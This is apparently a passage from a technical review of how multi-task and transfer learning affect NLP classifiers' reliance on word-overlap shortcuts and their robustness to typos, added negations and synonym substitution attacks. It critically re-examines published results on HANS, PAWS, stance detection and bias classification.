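| BERT, QQP | 90.8 | 91.3 | +0.5 |
| BERT, PAWS (Quora) | 36.1 | 45.9 | +9.8 |
| BERT, PAWS (Wikipedia) | 46.9 | 52.0 | +5.1 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 87.4 | 86.4 | −1.0 |
| RoBERTa, HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 | −1.3 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 91.5 | 91.7 | +0.2 |
| RoBERTa, PAWS (Quora) | 42.6 | 51.7 | +9.1 |
| RoBERTa, PAWS (Wikipedia) | 49.6 | 57.7 | +8.1 |

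Multi-task learning improved both encoders on PAWS. Clean accuracy on QQP barely changed, so it can't explain the gains. But even RoBERTa's 51.7% on the Quora pairs in PAWS is well below the 69% a model would get by never answering "paraphrase", so these models still relied heavily on word overlap.

On HANS, multi-task learning improved only BERT. RoBERTa Large scored 75.7% with it and 77.1% without it. The researchers suggested that RoBERTa's pre-training already lets it learn what it can from MNLI's exceptions. Multi-task learning also caused a consistent drop of about a point on MNLI for both Base models.

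The gain on HANS was also narrow, as the scores for its three equal parts show:

| Part of HANS | BERT, single-task | BERT, multi-task | RoBERTa, single-task | RoBERTa, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Constituent | 59.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| Subsequence | 52.7 | 53.1 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

The lexical overlap part accounts for about four fifths of BERT's total gain. The 2.8-point gain on the constituent part is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.8 points between single-task runs on that part. On the subsequence part, BERT stayed close to 50%, the score a model would get by answering "entailment" every time.

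Tu and colleagues connect this with the training data, where 85% of the 727 minority examples involve lexical overlap, leaving only about 110 for the other two parts.

The paper gives the standard deviation of single-task BERT on HANS as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another, with the same average. The HANS gain is significant at the 0.001 level if the deviation is 0.2, but the p-value is about 0.01 if it is 3.4. The larger figure is more plausible because scores on the separate parts of HANS varied by up to 4.9 points between runs, and those variations would have to cancel almost exactly to give an overall deviation of 0.2. The improvement is therefore probably real but less certain than the paper implies. This problem doesn't affect the PAWS gains on the Quora pairs, which are several times larger than the variation between runs.

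### Testing the cause

The other datasets could have helped in at least two ways. Their own exceptions might have made the encoder rely less on overlap, or the extra training might have helped the model learn from exceptions in the target dataset. Tu and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by removing data.

They first removed whole auxiliary datasets. BERT's score on HANS fell by 5.0 points without QQP, 3.6 without PAWS and 1.3 without SNLI. The paraphrase model's score on PAWS fell by 3.6 points without MNLI, 1.7 without SNLI and 0.6 without HANS. In both cases the other task's ordinary dataset (QQP or MNLI) helped most, which is somewhat surprising because both datasets reward reliance on word overlap. However, the HANS scores after these removals varied by up to 3.7 points between runs, so the ranking of QQP and PAWS is uncertain.

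They then removed minority examples from the paraphrase model's training data, and compared this with removing the same number of random examples:

| Removed from multi-task training | PAWS accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 | |
| 228 minority examples from QQP | 38.2 | −7.7 |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 minority examples from MNLI | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 random examples from MNLI | 45.0 | −0.9 |

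Removing 228 of QQP's 364,000 pairs eliminated most of the gain, leaving the score only 2.1 points above single-task BERT. Clean accuracy stayed at 91.3%. A possible objection to the main comparison is that multi-task training used smaller batches of target examples and so may have updated the weights more often. But batch size can't explain the drop, because the batches were the same with and without the 228 pairs.

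Tu and colleagues conclude from this that neither pre-training nor multi-task learning lets a model extrapolate to patterns absent from its training data. Both methods help the model make better use of the few relevant examples in the target dataset. This agrees with the theoretical point that the target's output layer needs target examples to learn how a pattern relates to its labels.

The experiment leaves two gaps, however. The multi-task model that scored 38.2% was trained without the 228 pairs, but the single-task model that scored 36.1% was trained with them. A single-task model trained without them might have scored as low as 31%, the result of calling every pair a paraphrase, so multi-task learning could still add about 7 points without any minority examples in QQP. The evidence that auxiliary exceptions don't matter is also incomplete, because removing the 727 pairs from MNLI left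 HANS, with 15,000 exceptions of its own, among the auxiliary datasets. Removing HANS alone also lowered the score only slightly, but the paper reports no run without both.

*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) examined debiasing methods, which change the training procedure to discourage a known shortcut, and found that minority examples weren't the main reason these methods worked. The methods also didn't address the reverse shortcut, in which a model treats low overlap as evidence against entailment. Minority examples may therefore explain the multi-task gains without explaining every improvement on HANS.

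### Adding examples that break the shortcut

A more direct approach is to add exceptions to the target dataset. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT trained on the enlarged dataset scored 100% on all six parts of HANS (three shortcuts, each with two labels), and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The gain is far larger than any from multi-task learning, but the method requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

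To find out whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they ran five further experiments and withheld six of the 30 templates from the added data each time. The results on withheld templates ranged from complete success to complete failure. These are some of them, with one sentence pair to illustrate each template:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | MNLI only | MNLI plus other templates |
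|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| The banker that thanked the judge called the artist. | The judge called the artist. | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | Non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
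| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Entailment | 100% | 3% |

The first row and the last two come from the same experiment. BERT had apparently not learned the difference between "unless" and "because", and answered "non-entailment" for nearly all sentences of this form. A general shift towards "non-entailment" may therefore have contributed to the perfect score in the first row. The second row is more convincing, because in the experiment behind it BERT still scored 100% and 94% on two of the three withheld entailment templates, though only 43% on the third.

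McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from an outside dataset, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" still holds when the animals swap places. With the added pairs, which contained no comparisons, accuracy on non-entailment pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT can therefore apply what it learned from the added pairs to some new patterns, if they are similar enough.

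### When more data for the same task helps or hurts

Adding ordinary NLI data has less predictable effects. Moradshahi, Palangi and colleagues (2019), in *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer Across NLP Tasks*, fine-tuned models on MNLI, then on SNLI, and tested them on HANS after each stage. They compared BERT with HUBERT, which adds a layer that represents each word as a combination of two vectors:

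$$x = s \otimes r$$

Here $s$ is meant to represent the word's meaning and $r$ its grammatical role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In principle, this should make it easier to distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", which use the same words in different roles.

The SNLI stage lowered BERT's HANS score from 63.6% to 61.0%. BERT became more accurate on pairs labelled entailment, but on non-entailment pairs its accuracy fell from 8.9% to 2.9% for the subsequence shortcut and from 25.2% to 9.4% for the constituent shortcut. Stronger reliance on those shortcuts would produce this pattern.

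HUBERT's score rose from 52.3% to 63.2%. Almost all of the gain came from non-entailment pairs in the lexical-overlap part, where accuracy rose from 8.4% to 70.0%. The same extra data had opposite effects on the two models, but HUBERT started far behind, and even after the SNLI stage it scored slightly below BERT trained on MNLI alone.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, held the model fixed and varied the data. They built a Chinese version of HANS with 1,941 pairs and tested XLM-R, an encoder pre-trained on many languages. All the NLI data went into one training set, so this is transfer between languages and not multi-task learning with separate output layers. The scores are averages over five seeds:

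| Training data | Chinese HANS |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million English pairs | 69.6 |
| The same, plus 50,000 pairs written in Chinese (OCNLI) | 78.8 |
| The same, plus 390,000 pairs machine-translated into Chinese (XNLI) | 66.9 |

Adding OCNLI to the English training data raised XLM-R's accuracy by 9.3 points, while adding a dataset almost eight times as large lowered it by 2.7. The gain didn't come from OCNLI alone, since XLM-R scored just 61.8% when trained only on OCNLI. Unlike the multi-task gain on English HANS, this one came mostly from examples that test the subsequence shortcut, where accuracy rose from 47.1% to 71.2%.

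OCNLI had an advantage, though, because the extra training data resembled the test. Hu and colleagues had based their test templates on sentence patterns they found in OCNLI. OCNLI may also contain relatively more exceptions to the shortcuts. About 20% of its pairs that fit the shortcuts have a label other than entailment, compared with about 11% in MNLI by McCoy and colleagues' count.

The translated data sometimes helped. Adding it to OCNLI, without the English pairs, raised XLM-R's score from 61.8% to 70.3%, but lowered the score of a RoBERTa model pre-trained on Chinese from 71.7% to 69.3%. A dataset's value evidently depends on the encoder and the other training data, as well as on its own quality.

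### How much the random seed matters

All these comparisons assume that repeating the same training would give a similar result. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested this by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS, they differed widely in one of the six parts:

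| Non-entailment pairs in HANS | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A researcher who trained only one model could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes it into account.

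The variation is greatest in lexical overlap, which is also where multi-task learning helped BERT. Each part is a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point range in this one changes the total score by about 8 points, more than the multi-task gain of 5.7. With one run of each method, the seed alone could easily have produced that gain.

Tu and colleagues averaged five runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation, and their results for lexical overlap are stronger evidence against it. Multi-task BERT averaged 89.5% over both labels, so it must have got at least 79% of the non-entailment pairs right, even if it made no mistakes on the others. None of the 100 single-task models, which were trained for only three epochs, exceeded 55% on these pairs. By the same calculation, single-task BERT trained for 20 epochs averaged at least 52%, close to the best of the 100. Differences in software and settings may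 have contributed, but chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain either the benefit of longer training or all of the further benefit from multi-task learning.

HANS has 30,000 pairs, so one might expect chance variation to average out. If each prediction varied independently between runs, the standard deviation of the total score could be no more than 0.3 points. But Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, showed that the predictions vary together. For $N$ examples, with $c_i$ equal to 1 if the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the variance of accuracy is

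$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\right)$$

The second sum is large for HANS because 1,000 pairs share each template, and a model that gets one right tends to get many of the others right. After adjusting for the size of each dataset, Zhou and colleagues found that scores varied 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI for BERT Base, and 15 times as much for RoBERTa Base. Scores on one arithmetic stress test varied even more for both models.

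They also found that accuracy on MNLI during training predicted accuracy on HANS poorly. This affects the multi-task experiments, because Tu and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on ordinary validation data. That choice avoids tuning on the challenge set, but it means the HANS score depends partly on chance.

The differences between runs seem to reflect different solutions, not just noise around a single one. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit MNLI equally well. Later work on the same 100 models, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It found that the models that used grammar and those that mostly counted words fell into separate regions of low loss. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) links such instability to the training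 data and to a bias towards simple rules, which suggests that better data could make results more consistent as well as more accurate.

Variation this large weakens some of the other comparisons. BERT's 2.6-point loss after the SNLI stage could be chance, especially since Moradshahi and colleagues reported the best of at least three seeds for each model. HUBERT's 10.9-point gain is less likely to be chance, although using the best run makes its size uncertain. For Chinese HANS, the 9.3-point gain from OCNLI is better supported than the 2.7-point loss from translated data, which is small enough that a different set of five seeds might have reversed it.

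## Experiments with typos, negations and word substitutions

Tu and colleagues measured gains on HANS and PAWS, but those gains concerned a single shortcut. Three other studies tested how classifiers with extra training handle edits to ordinary examples, such as misspellings, irrelevant negations and synonyms. These classifiers usually scored higher on unaltered text, but in most comparisons they also lost a larger share of that score when the text changed.

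### Ten stance datasets and three edits

Schiller and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Large on their ten stance datasets in four ways. They started from either BERT's or MT-DNN's weights, and trained on either one dataset at a time or all ten together.

They scored the models by macro F1, because accuracy can mislead when one label is very common, and in four of the datasets a single label covers more than 70% of the examples. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right) and recall (the share of examples with that label that the model finds). Macro F1 averages these scores over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The clean scores, averaged over datasets and five seeds, were as follows:

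| Starting weights | Trained on one dataset | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.618 | 0.659 |
| MT-DNN | 0.652 | 0.670 |

They then made three altered copies of every test set:

- For the spelling test, they swapped two letters in one word and replaced a letter in another word with its neighbour on the keyboard. They did this in the topic as well as the comment.
- For the negation test, they put "false is not true and" in front of every sentence.
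- For the paraphrase test, they translated the text into German and back.

These tests covered only two of the four kinds of model: BERT trained on one dataset at a time, and MT-DNN trained on all ten (the "combined model" below). Percentages are changes from the clean score.

| Test set | Single-dataset BERT | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| Misspelled | 0.557 (−9.9%) | 0.577 (−13.9%) |
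| Negation added | 0.591 (−4.3%) | 0.587 (−12.3%) |
| Paraphrased | 0.601 (−2.8%) | 0.638 (−4.7%) |

The combined model lost a larger share of its score on every test. It still scored higher on eight of the ten datasets when the text was misspelled or paraphrased, but lower on eight of the ten in the negation test.

Nearly half of the combined model's average advantage on clean text comes from one small dataset of claims from Wikipedia, which has 935 training examples. Single-dataset BERT scored 0.535 on it, not far above the 0.486 for random guessing, while the combined model scored 0.777. Without this dataset, the combined model's average lead on misspelled text shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6, and its average deficit on the negation test grows from 0.4 points to 2.1.

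The negation result is therefore the strongest evidence that the extra training did harm. It also holds where both models had learned the task well. On a dataset of claims from debating websites, single-dataset BERT scored 0.801 and the combined model scored 0.837. Adding the phrase lowered their scores by 1.6 and 8.8 points, respectively.

The larger losses could have come from the nine GLUE tasks, the ten stance datasets or the combination, and the experiment can't show which. Schiller and colleagues had trained the two intermediate models, BERT on all ten datasets and MT-DNN on one at a time, but they didn't report attacks on either.

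### The resilience scores

Schiller and colleagues summarised the three tests with a resilience score from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. If $f(s,a)$ is the score of model $s$ on the examples from attack $a$, and $c_a$ is the share of those examples that are correct, then

$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_a c_a\, f(s,a)}{\sum_a c_a}$$

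The weights $c_a$ reduce the influence of attacks that produce many faulty examples. Thorne and colleagues had good reason to use them, because one of their paraphrasing attacks seemed the most damaging even though only 34% of its examples were grammatical and correctly labelled.

For the stance models, the weights were 1 for negation, 0.584 for spelling and 0.484 for paraphrase. The combined model scored 59.6% and single-dataset BERT scored 58.4%, so the combined model was slightly more resilient by this measure.

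Schiller and colleagues objected that the score ignores how far each model falls from its clean score $f(s,t)$. They proposed a relative version:

$$\text{Resilience}_{\text{rel}}(s) = 1 - \left|\frac{\sum_a c_a\,\big(f(s,t) - f(s,a)\big)}{\sum_a c_a}\right|$$

This gives 96.6% for single-dataset BERT (a weighted average loss of 3.4 points) and 92.7% for the combined model (a loss of 7.3), which reverses the order. The conclusion that the extra training severely reduced robustness is based on this version. Like the attack success rate, this version favours a classifier that ignores its input.

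Anyone recalculating these figures should use the 2021 journal article. In their 2020 preprint, Schiller and colleagues printed the term in the sum as $1 - f(s,t) - f(s,a)$, apparently with a sign error. For single-dataset BERT on the negation test, that comes to $1 - 0.618 - 0.591 = -0.209$. The printed formula could not have produced the preprint's values for any model, but they do follow from one minus the weighted loss.

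The journal's separate figures for each attack have another problem. With only one attack, $c_a$ cancels out of the formula, so the spelling test should give 93.9% for single-dataset BERT and 90.7% for the combined model. The article reports 96.4% and 94.6%, which result from multiplying each loss by 0.584 without dividing by it again. The order of the models is the same either way.

The weights are rough. Two people compared 250 paraphrases with the originals and judged on average that 48.4% kept the meaning, with only moderate agreement between them. In the preprint, one author alone had put the figure at 63%. For the spelling test, the researchers used a readability formula based on word and sentence length, and counted an example as faulty if the typos raised its estimated school grade. This is a weak indication of whether people would still understand the text. However, the weights hardly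 matter here. With equal weights, the combined model still does slightly better on the first score, by 60.1% to 58.3%, and single-dataset BERT still does better on the relative score, by 96.5% to 93.1%.

A low weight also doesn't remove the faulty examples from the test. About half of the paraphrases changed the meaning, yet both models kept more than 95% of their clean score. Schiller and colleagues took this as a sign that the models respond mainly to certain key words. That may be right, but a paraphrase can change a sentence's meaning without changing its stance. One paraphrase turned a girl's complaint about having to wear what everyone else wears into "It does not want to carry what all others bear", which means something different but still sounds like an objection.

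### Did the models learn biases from the extra data?

To find out why the combined model lost more, Schiller and colleagues retrained both models on 10%, 30% and 70% of the stance data. The losses below are the weighted averages from the relative resilience score, in points.

| Share of training data | Single-dataset BERT, clean F1 | Loss | Combined model, clean F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.490 | 1.6 | 0.586 | 3.1 |
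| 30% | 0.556 | 2.4 | 0.632 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 0.603 | 3.1 | 0.662 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 0.618 | 3.4 | 0.670 | 7.3 |

The difference between the two losses grew from 1.5 points to 3.9 as the training data increased, mostly because of the negation test. Schiller and colleagues concluded that the models were overfitting to biases in the data. For example, if "not" appears more often in comments that oppose a topic, a model may learn to treat the word as a sign of opposition, and the phrase "false is not true" would then mislead it.

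These figures support the explanation less directly than they first seem to. Both models lost more as their training data grew, and the combined model lost about twice as much as single-dataset BERT at every size. A classifier trained on very little data also scores closer to chance, so its score has less room to fall. To allow for this, each loss can be expressed as a share of the score above 0.363, the average for random guessing on these datasets. By that measure, single-dataset BERT lost about 13% at every size, while the combined model's loss rose from 14% with a tenth of the data to 24% with all of it. This suggests that something in the larger pool of data made the combined model more fragile.

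It remains uncertain whether the models relied on an association between "not" and opposition. When Naik and colleagues added a very similar phrase to NLI examples, most of the additional errors were predictions of "neutral" rather than "contradiction". Schiller and colleagues didn't report which wrong labels their models chose. They also cut every input to 100 subword tokens, so adding a phrase to each sentence pushed some of the original text out of long inputs. A control phrase of the same length without a negation would have separated these effects.

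Additional training can also make models better at handling negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) added a pre-training task for encoders, with examples that add or remove negation. This improved most of the models on a reading comprehension test about negation. The extra task required the encoder to process negation, whereas on the stance datasets, simply reacting to the word "not" perhaps helped the model.

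### How a typo changes the input

Schiller and colleagues blamed the way BERT divides text into word fragments, or sub-words, rather than any biases about spelling that their models had learned. BERT's vocabulary contains about 30,000 of these fragments, including most common words in full. For any other word, the program takes the longest fragment in the vocabulary that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what follows, and so on to the end.

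The spelling test changed "So much easier for parents!", a comment on extending the school day, to "So much esaier for oarents!", and the predicted label changed from support to opposition. BERT learned a vector for "easier" from many sentences but has none for "esaier", so it receives the fragments "esa" and "ier" instead. For "oarents" it receives "o", "are" and "nts". The vectors for these fragments have little to do with ease or parents because the fragments occur in unrelated words.

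Experiments with other ways of representing words support this account. *CharacterBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that builds each word's vector from its letters. On a medical NLI dataset, this version scored less than one F1 point higher than ordinary BERT on clean text, but about five points higher when 40% of the words in the test set had a typo. *TokSuite* (2025) found that models tended to be more vulnerable to typing errors if their vocabulary kept whole words together, because one wrong letter could break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

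However, an unfamiliar split may not be enough to cause an error. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that language models are robust when correctly spelled text is divided in unusual ways, such as "cat" into "c" and "at". All the letters are still there in order, and a large model can apparently put them back together. A typo removes or rearranges letters as well as changing the split. Rare fragments seem to add to the problem. In *LiteToken* (2026), misspellings lowered the performance of two Qwen-3 models by 1.78% and 0.98%, and removing rarely used fragments from the vocabulary reduced these losses to 0.82% and 0.29%.

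*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) found that typos in informative words harmed BERT's performance the most, so a random typo usually does less harm than one deliberately placed in an informative word.

Both stance models used the same vocabulary, so they split each misspelled word into the same fragments. The sub-word explanation can therefore explain why both lost accuracy, but not why the combined model lost more. Perhaps the combined model had learned to rely more heavily on particular words, so typos in those words affected it more.

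### Character swaps against MT-DNN

Murali compared BERT with MT-DNN on SNLI and SciTail, a two-label NLI dataset built from science questions. In each example, Murali swapped one or two randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring letters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | No swap | One swap | Two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 90.5 | 59.2 | 39.9 |
| MT-DNN, SNLI | 91.6 | 55.0 | 49.6 |
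| BERT, SciTail | 93.5 | 63.5 | 43.6 |
| MT-DNN, SciTail | 95.0 | 78.8 | 62.8 |

On SciTail, MT-DNN was clearly better after both one and two swaps. On SNLI, MT-DNN lost more points than BERT after one swap (36.6 versus 31.3) but was almost ten points ahead after two. Murali concluded that MT-DNN is inherently more resilient because of its multi-task training, which three of the four comparisons support.

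This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a short preprint by a high-school student, with no repeated runs or error estimates. Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. On SNLI, the first swap lowered MT-DNN's score by 36.6 points and the second by only 5.4.

Murali's losses are also larger than other studies would suggest. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) searched for the single swap most likely to fool a BERT sentiment classifier, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 64.1%. A random swap should do less harm, yet BERT lost about 30 points on both datasets with Murali's. The tasks differ, and NLI may be more sensitive to a damaged word. But when Schiller and colleagues put two typos into each half of every input, BERT trained on a single dataset lost only 6 points of F1.

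Murali also tried correcting the spelling before the text reaches MT-DNN. The corrector is a semi-character network, which represents each word by three vectors joined together:

$$x_n = \begin{bmatrix} b_n \\ i_n \\ e_n \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $b_n$ identifies the first letter of word $n$, $e_n$ identifies the last, and $i_n$ counts the letters in between without recording their order. An LSTM reads these vectors in sequence and predicts the intended word from its letters and its context. With the corrector, MT-DNN scored 87.4% on SNLI after one swap and 86.3% after two. On SciTail it scored 89.5% and 88.7%. The corrector lowered scores on unaltered text by at most 0.3 points. Most of the remaining errors involved specialised words such as "photosynthesis".

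The test suited the corrector unusually well because its network can't detect swaps between letters inside a word. "Game" and "gmae", for example, have the same first letter, last letter and letters in between, so they produce identical vectors. Pruthi and colleagues tested a similar corrector on more kinds of typo, always choosing the most damaging one. It brought BERT's accuracy back to 88.3% for swapped letters, but only to 81.1% for deleted letters and 78.0% for added ones.

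Even without multi-task training, BERT recovered almost completely from swaps in that experiment. Murali didn't test BERT with the corrector, so nothing indicates that multi-task learning adds much once a program has corrected the spelling.

Pruthi and colleagues also found one reason sub-words help an attacker. In an older classifier with a fixed list of whole words, most misspellings turn a word into the same "unknown" symbol, so trying a hundred different typos gains the attacker little. In BERT, nearly every typo produces a different set of sub-words, so the attacker can keep trying until one works. The number of alternatives matters only for deliberate attacks, not for accidental typos.

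### Word substitutions after intermediate fine-tuning

The largest of the three comparisons deals with synonyms. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) used three datasets of biased and unbiased texts, one each for hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned ten models on 600 examples from a target dataset. In the transfer condition, they first trained each model on 12,000 examples from one of the other two datasets. They adjusted the training length so that both conditions reached a similar training loss on the target.

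They then attacked every classifier with TextFooler and with A2T, a faster synonym attack. A2T uses the gradient of the loss to find the important words, so it needs access to the model's weights.

The main results form 30 rows, one for each model and target dataset, averaged over the two attacks and the two possible first datasets. After the extra stage:

- Clean accuracy rose in 20 rows.
- The attack success rate rose in 25.
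- Accuracy under attack fell in 22, rose in 7 and stayed the same in one.

Gains in clean accuracy rarely made up for the higher attack success rate. In 15 of the 20 rows where clean accuracy rose, accuracy under attack fell. Averaged over all 30 rows, the extra stage raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 76.4%, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 40.8% to 38.7% and raised the attack success rate from 46.2% to 49.4%.

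The largest losses were much bigger than the average. BERT's clean accuracy on gender bias was 76.8% without the extra stage and 76.5% after training on political bias first. Under TextFooler, its accuracy was 29.3% without the extra stage and 17.3% with it. Because clean accuracy was nearly the same, BERT was less robust with the extra stage by every score.

(The article's text gives a 20.4% rise in attack success for GPT-2 as a result on hate speech. Its own table has that figure under gender bias, where the rate went from 39.7% to 47.8%. On hate speech it rose by just 1.9%.)

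If each row were an independent coin toss, 25 or more rises out of 30 would occur about once in 6,000 trials. The rows aren't fully independent, since all ten models classify the same texts, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. Individual rows are much less certain because Turbal and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds and compared all the transfer results in a row with the same baseline model. One unusually robust baseline would make all of those results look worse.

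The design also cannot show whether the harm comes from the change of dataset or from more training on labelled text, because the transfer models were trained on 12,600 labelled examples and the baselines on 600. A third group trained on 12,600 examples from the target dataset would have separated these two causes. In the stance experiments, single-dataset BERT also lost more points as its training set grew, which gives some reason to suspect the additional training.

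### Model size and LoRA

Turbal and colleagues concluded that the extra stage harmed larger models less. The table shows average changes over the three target datasets, in percentage points, and the number of cases in which attack success rose. Each model had 12 cases, one for each combination of six dataset orderings and two attacks.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Cases with a rise |
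|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 110 million | +6.4 | −4.8 | 11 |
| BERT Large | 340 million | +1.6 | −0.4 | 9 |
| RoBERTa Base | 125 million | +7.6 | −5.6 | 12 |
| RoBERTa Large | 355 million | +4.1 | −2.6 | 8 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | +4.9 | −3.0 | 10 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | +4.8 | −1.9 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 762 million | +0.6 | −0.3 | 6 |
| GPT-2 XL (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | +2.6 | −2.1 | 9 |
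| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | +0.6 | −0.8 | 7 |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | −1.2 | +0.7 | 5 |

The averages for the seven fully fine-tuned models fit the claim, but some individual results do not. RoBERTa Large's attack success rate on political bias rose from 35.5% to 47.4%, the largest relative rise in any of the 30 rows.

For the three largest models, the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It keeps a pre-trained weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns and the narrow side of $A$ and $B$ is 8, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

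Turbal and colleagues suggested that ordinary fine-tuning may overwrite useful knowledge from pre-training, and that LoRA largely avoids this because the original weights stay fixed. In their experiments, Phi-2 became slightly more robust on average, but GPT-2 XL with LoRA did worse than the smaller GPT-2 Large without it. No model was fine-tuned both with and without LoRA, so the effects of model size and LoRA can't be separated.

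Larger models weren't much better protected in absolute terms either. Before the extra stage, Gemma 2B had the highest average attack success rate of the ten models, at 56%.

### Adversarial examples in a sequence of datasets

Turbal and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training could limit the damage. They trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and tested the final model on all three. In a second run, 10% of the training examples were adversarial. These are the final results against A2T, in per cent:

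| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 69.9 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Political bias | 62.4 | 68.2 | 45.2 | 48.9 |
| Gender bias | 70.6 | 68.6 | 47.3 | 50.3 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack on two of the three datasets but lowered the final accuracy on hate speech, the first dataset in the sequence. Turbal and colleagues write that early exposure to adversarial examples helped most on hate speech, but they compared each model with its own earlier results. Between the first and last stages, the adversarially trained model did improve more on hate speech than the model without adversarial training, from 50.3% to 52.5%, but it had started four points lower and never caught up.

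They also claim that larger models benefit more from adversarial training, but the figures behind this claim look unreliable. In the TextFooler results without adversarial training, BERT Large's attack success rates are exactly 4.49 points below BERT Base's in all six evaluations, which real experiments would almost never produce. The GPT-2 Large results are identical with and without adversarial training. These problems are in the appendix on adversarial training, not the 30 main rows, but they are a reason to replicate the main result.

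### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have published a repeat of any of these three comparisons on newer models. The closest work involves instruction tuning, in which a language model trains on many tasks phrased as written instructions. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the T5 language model with Flan-T5, a version of it tuned on over a thousand tasks. Both lost a great deal of accuracy under attack on IMDb reviews, and the study suggests that instruction tuning can make a model easier to compromise. Flan-T5 became more robust with size. Under attack, the accuracy of its smallest version fell from 84.5% to 8.8%, and that of its largest, with 11 billion parameters, from 91.2% to 31.0%.

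How a model combines its tasks may matter as much as the number of tasks. *An Information-theoretic Multi-task Representation Learning Framework for Natural Language Understanding* (2025) introduces a training objective meant to keep noise out of the shared features. With RoBERTa as the encoder, this objective scored on average 27.8% higher under adversarial noise than multi-task training with equal weights. But the researchers added the noise directly to the word vectors, so the result may not carry over to real typos or synonyms. The comparison is also between two kinds of multi-task learning, not with single-task learning.

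Ordinary typos seem to be a smaller problem for recent language models, at least in classification. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen models lost almost no accuracy on a multilingual NLI dataset at a typo rate of 10%. OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English, lost less than ten points even at a rate of 70%. Typos did more harm on tasks that required several steps of reasoning. On mathematical word problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest rate.

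## Trials of remedies during transfer and multi-task training

Developers who want the accuracy gained from other datasets without the added fragility can change the loss function, the training data or both. Turbal and colleagues added adversarial examples to a sequence of datasets. Most other trials started with a classifier trained on a single dataset, so they show how much robustness a remedy adds but not whether it restores robustness lost during transfer.

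### Adversarial training on word vectors

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training texts as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each text within a small distance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ stands for the word vectors of a text, $\delta$ is a change to them, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any single entry may change. The inner maximization searches for the most harmful change, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Working on vectors lets the search follow a gradient, which takes much less computation than trying replacement words.

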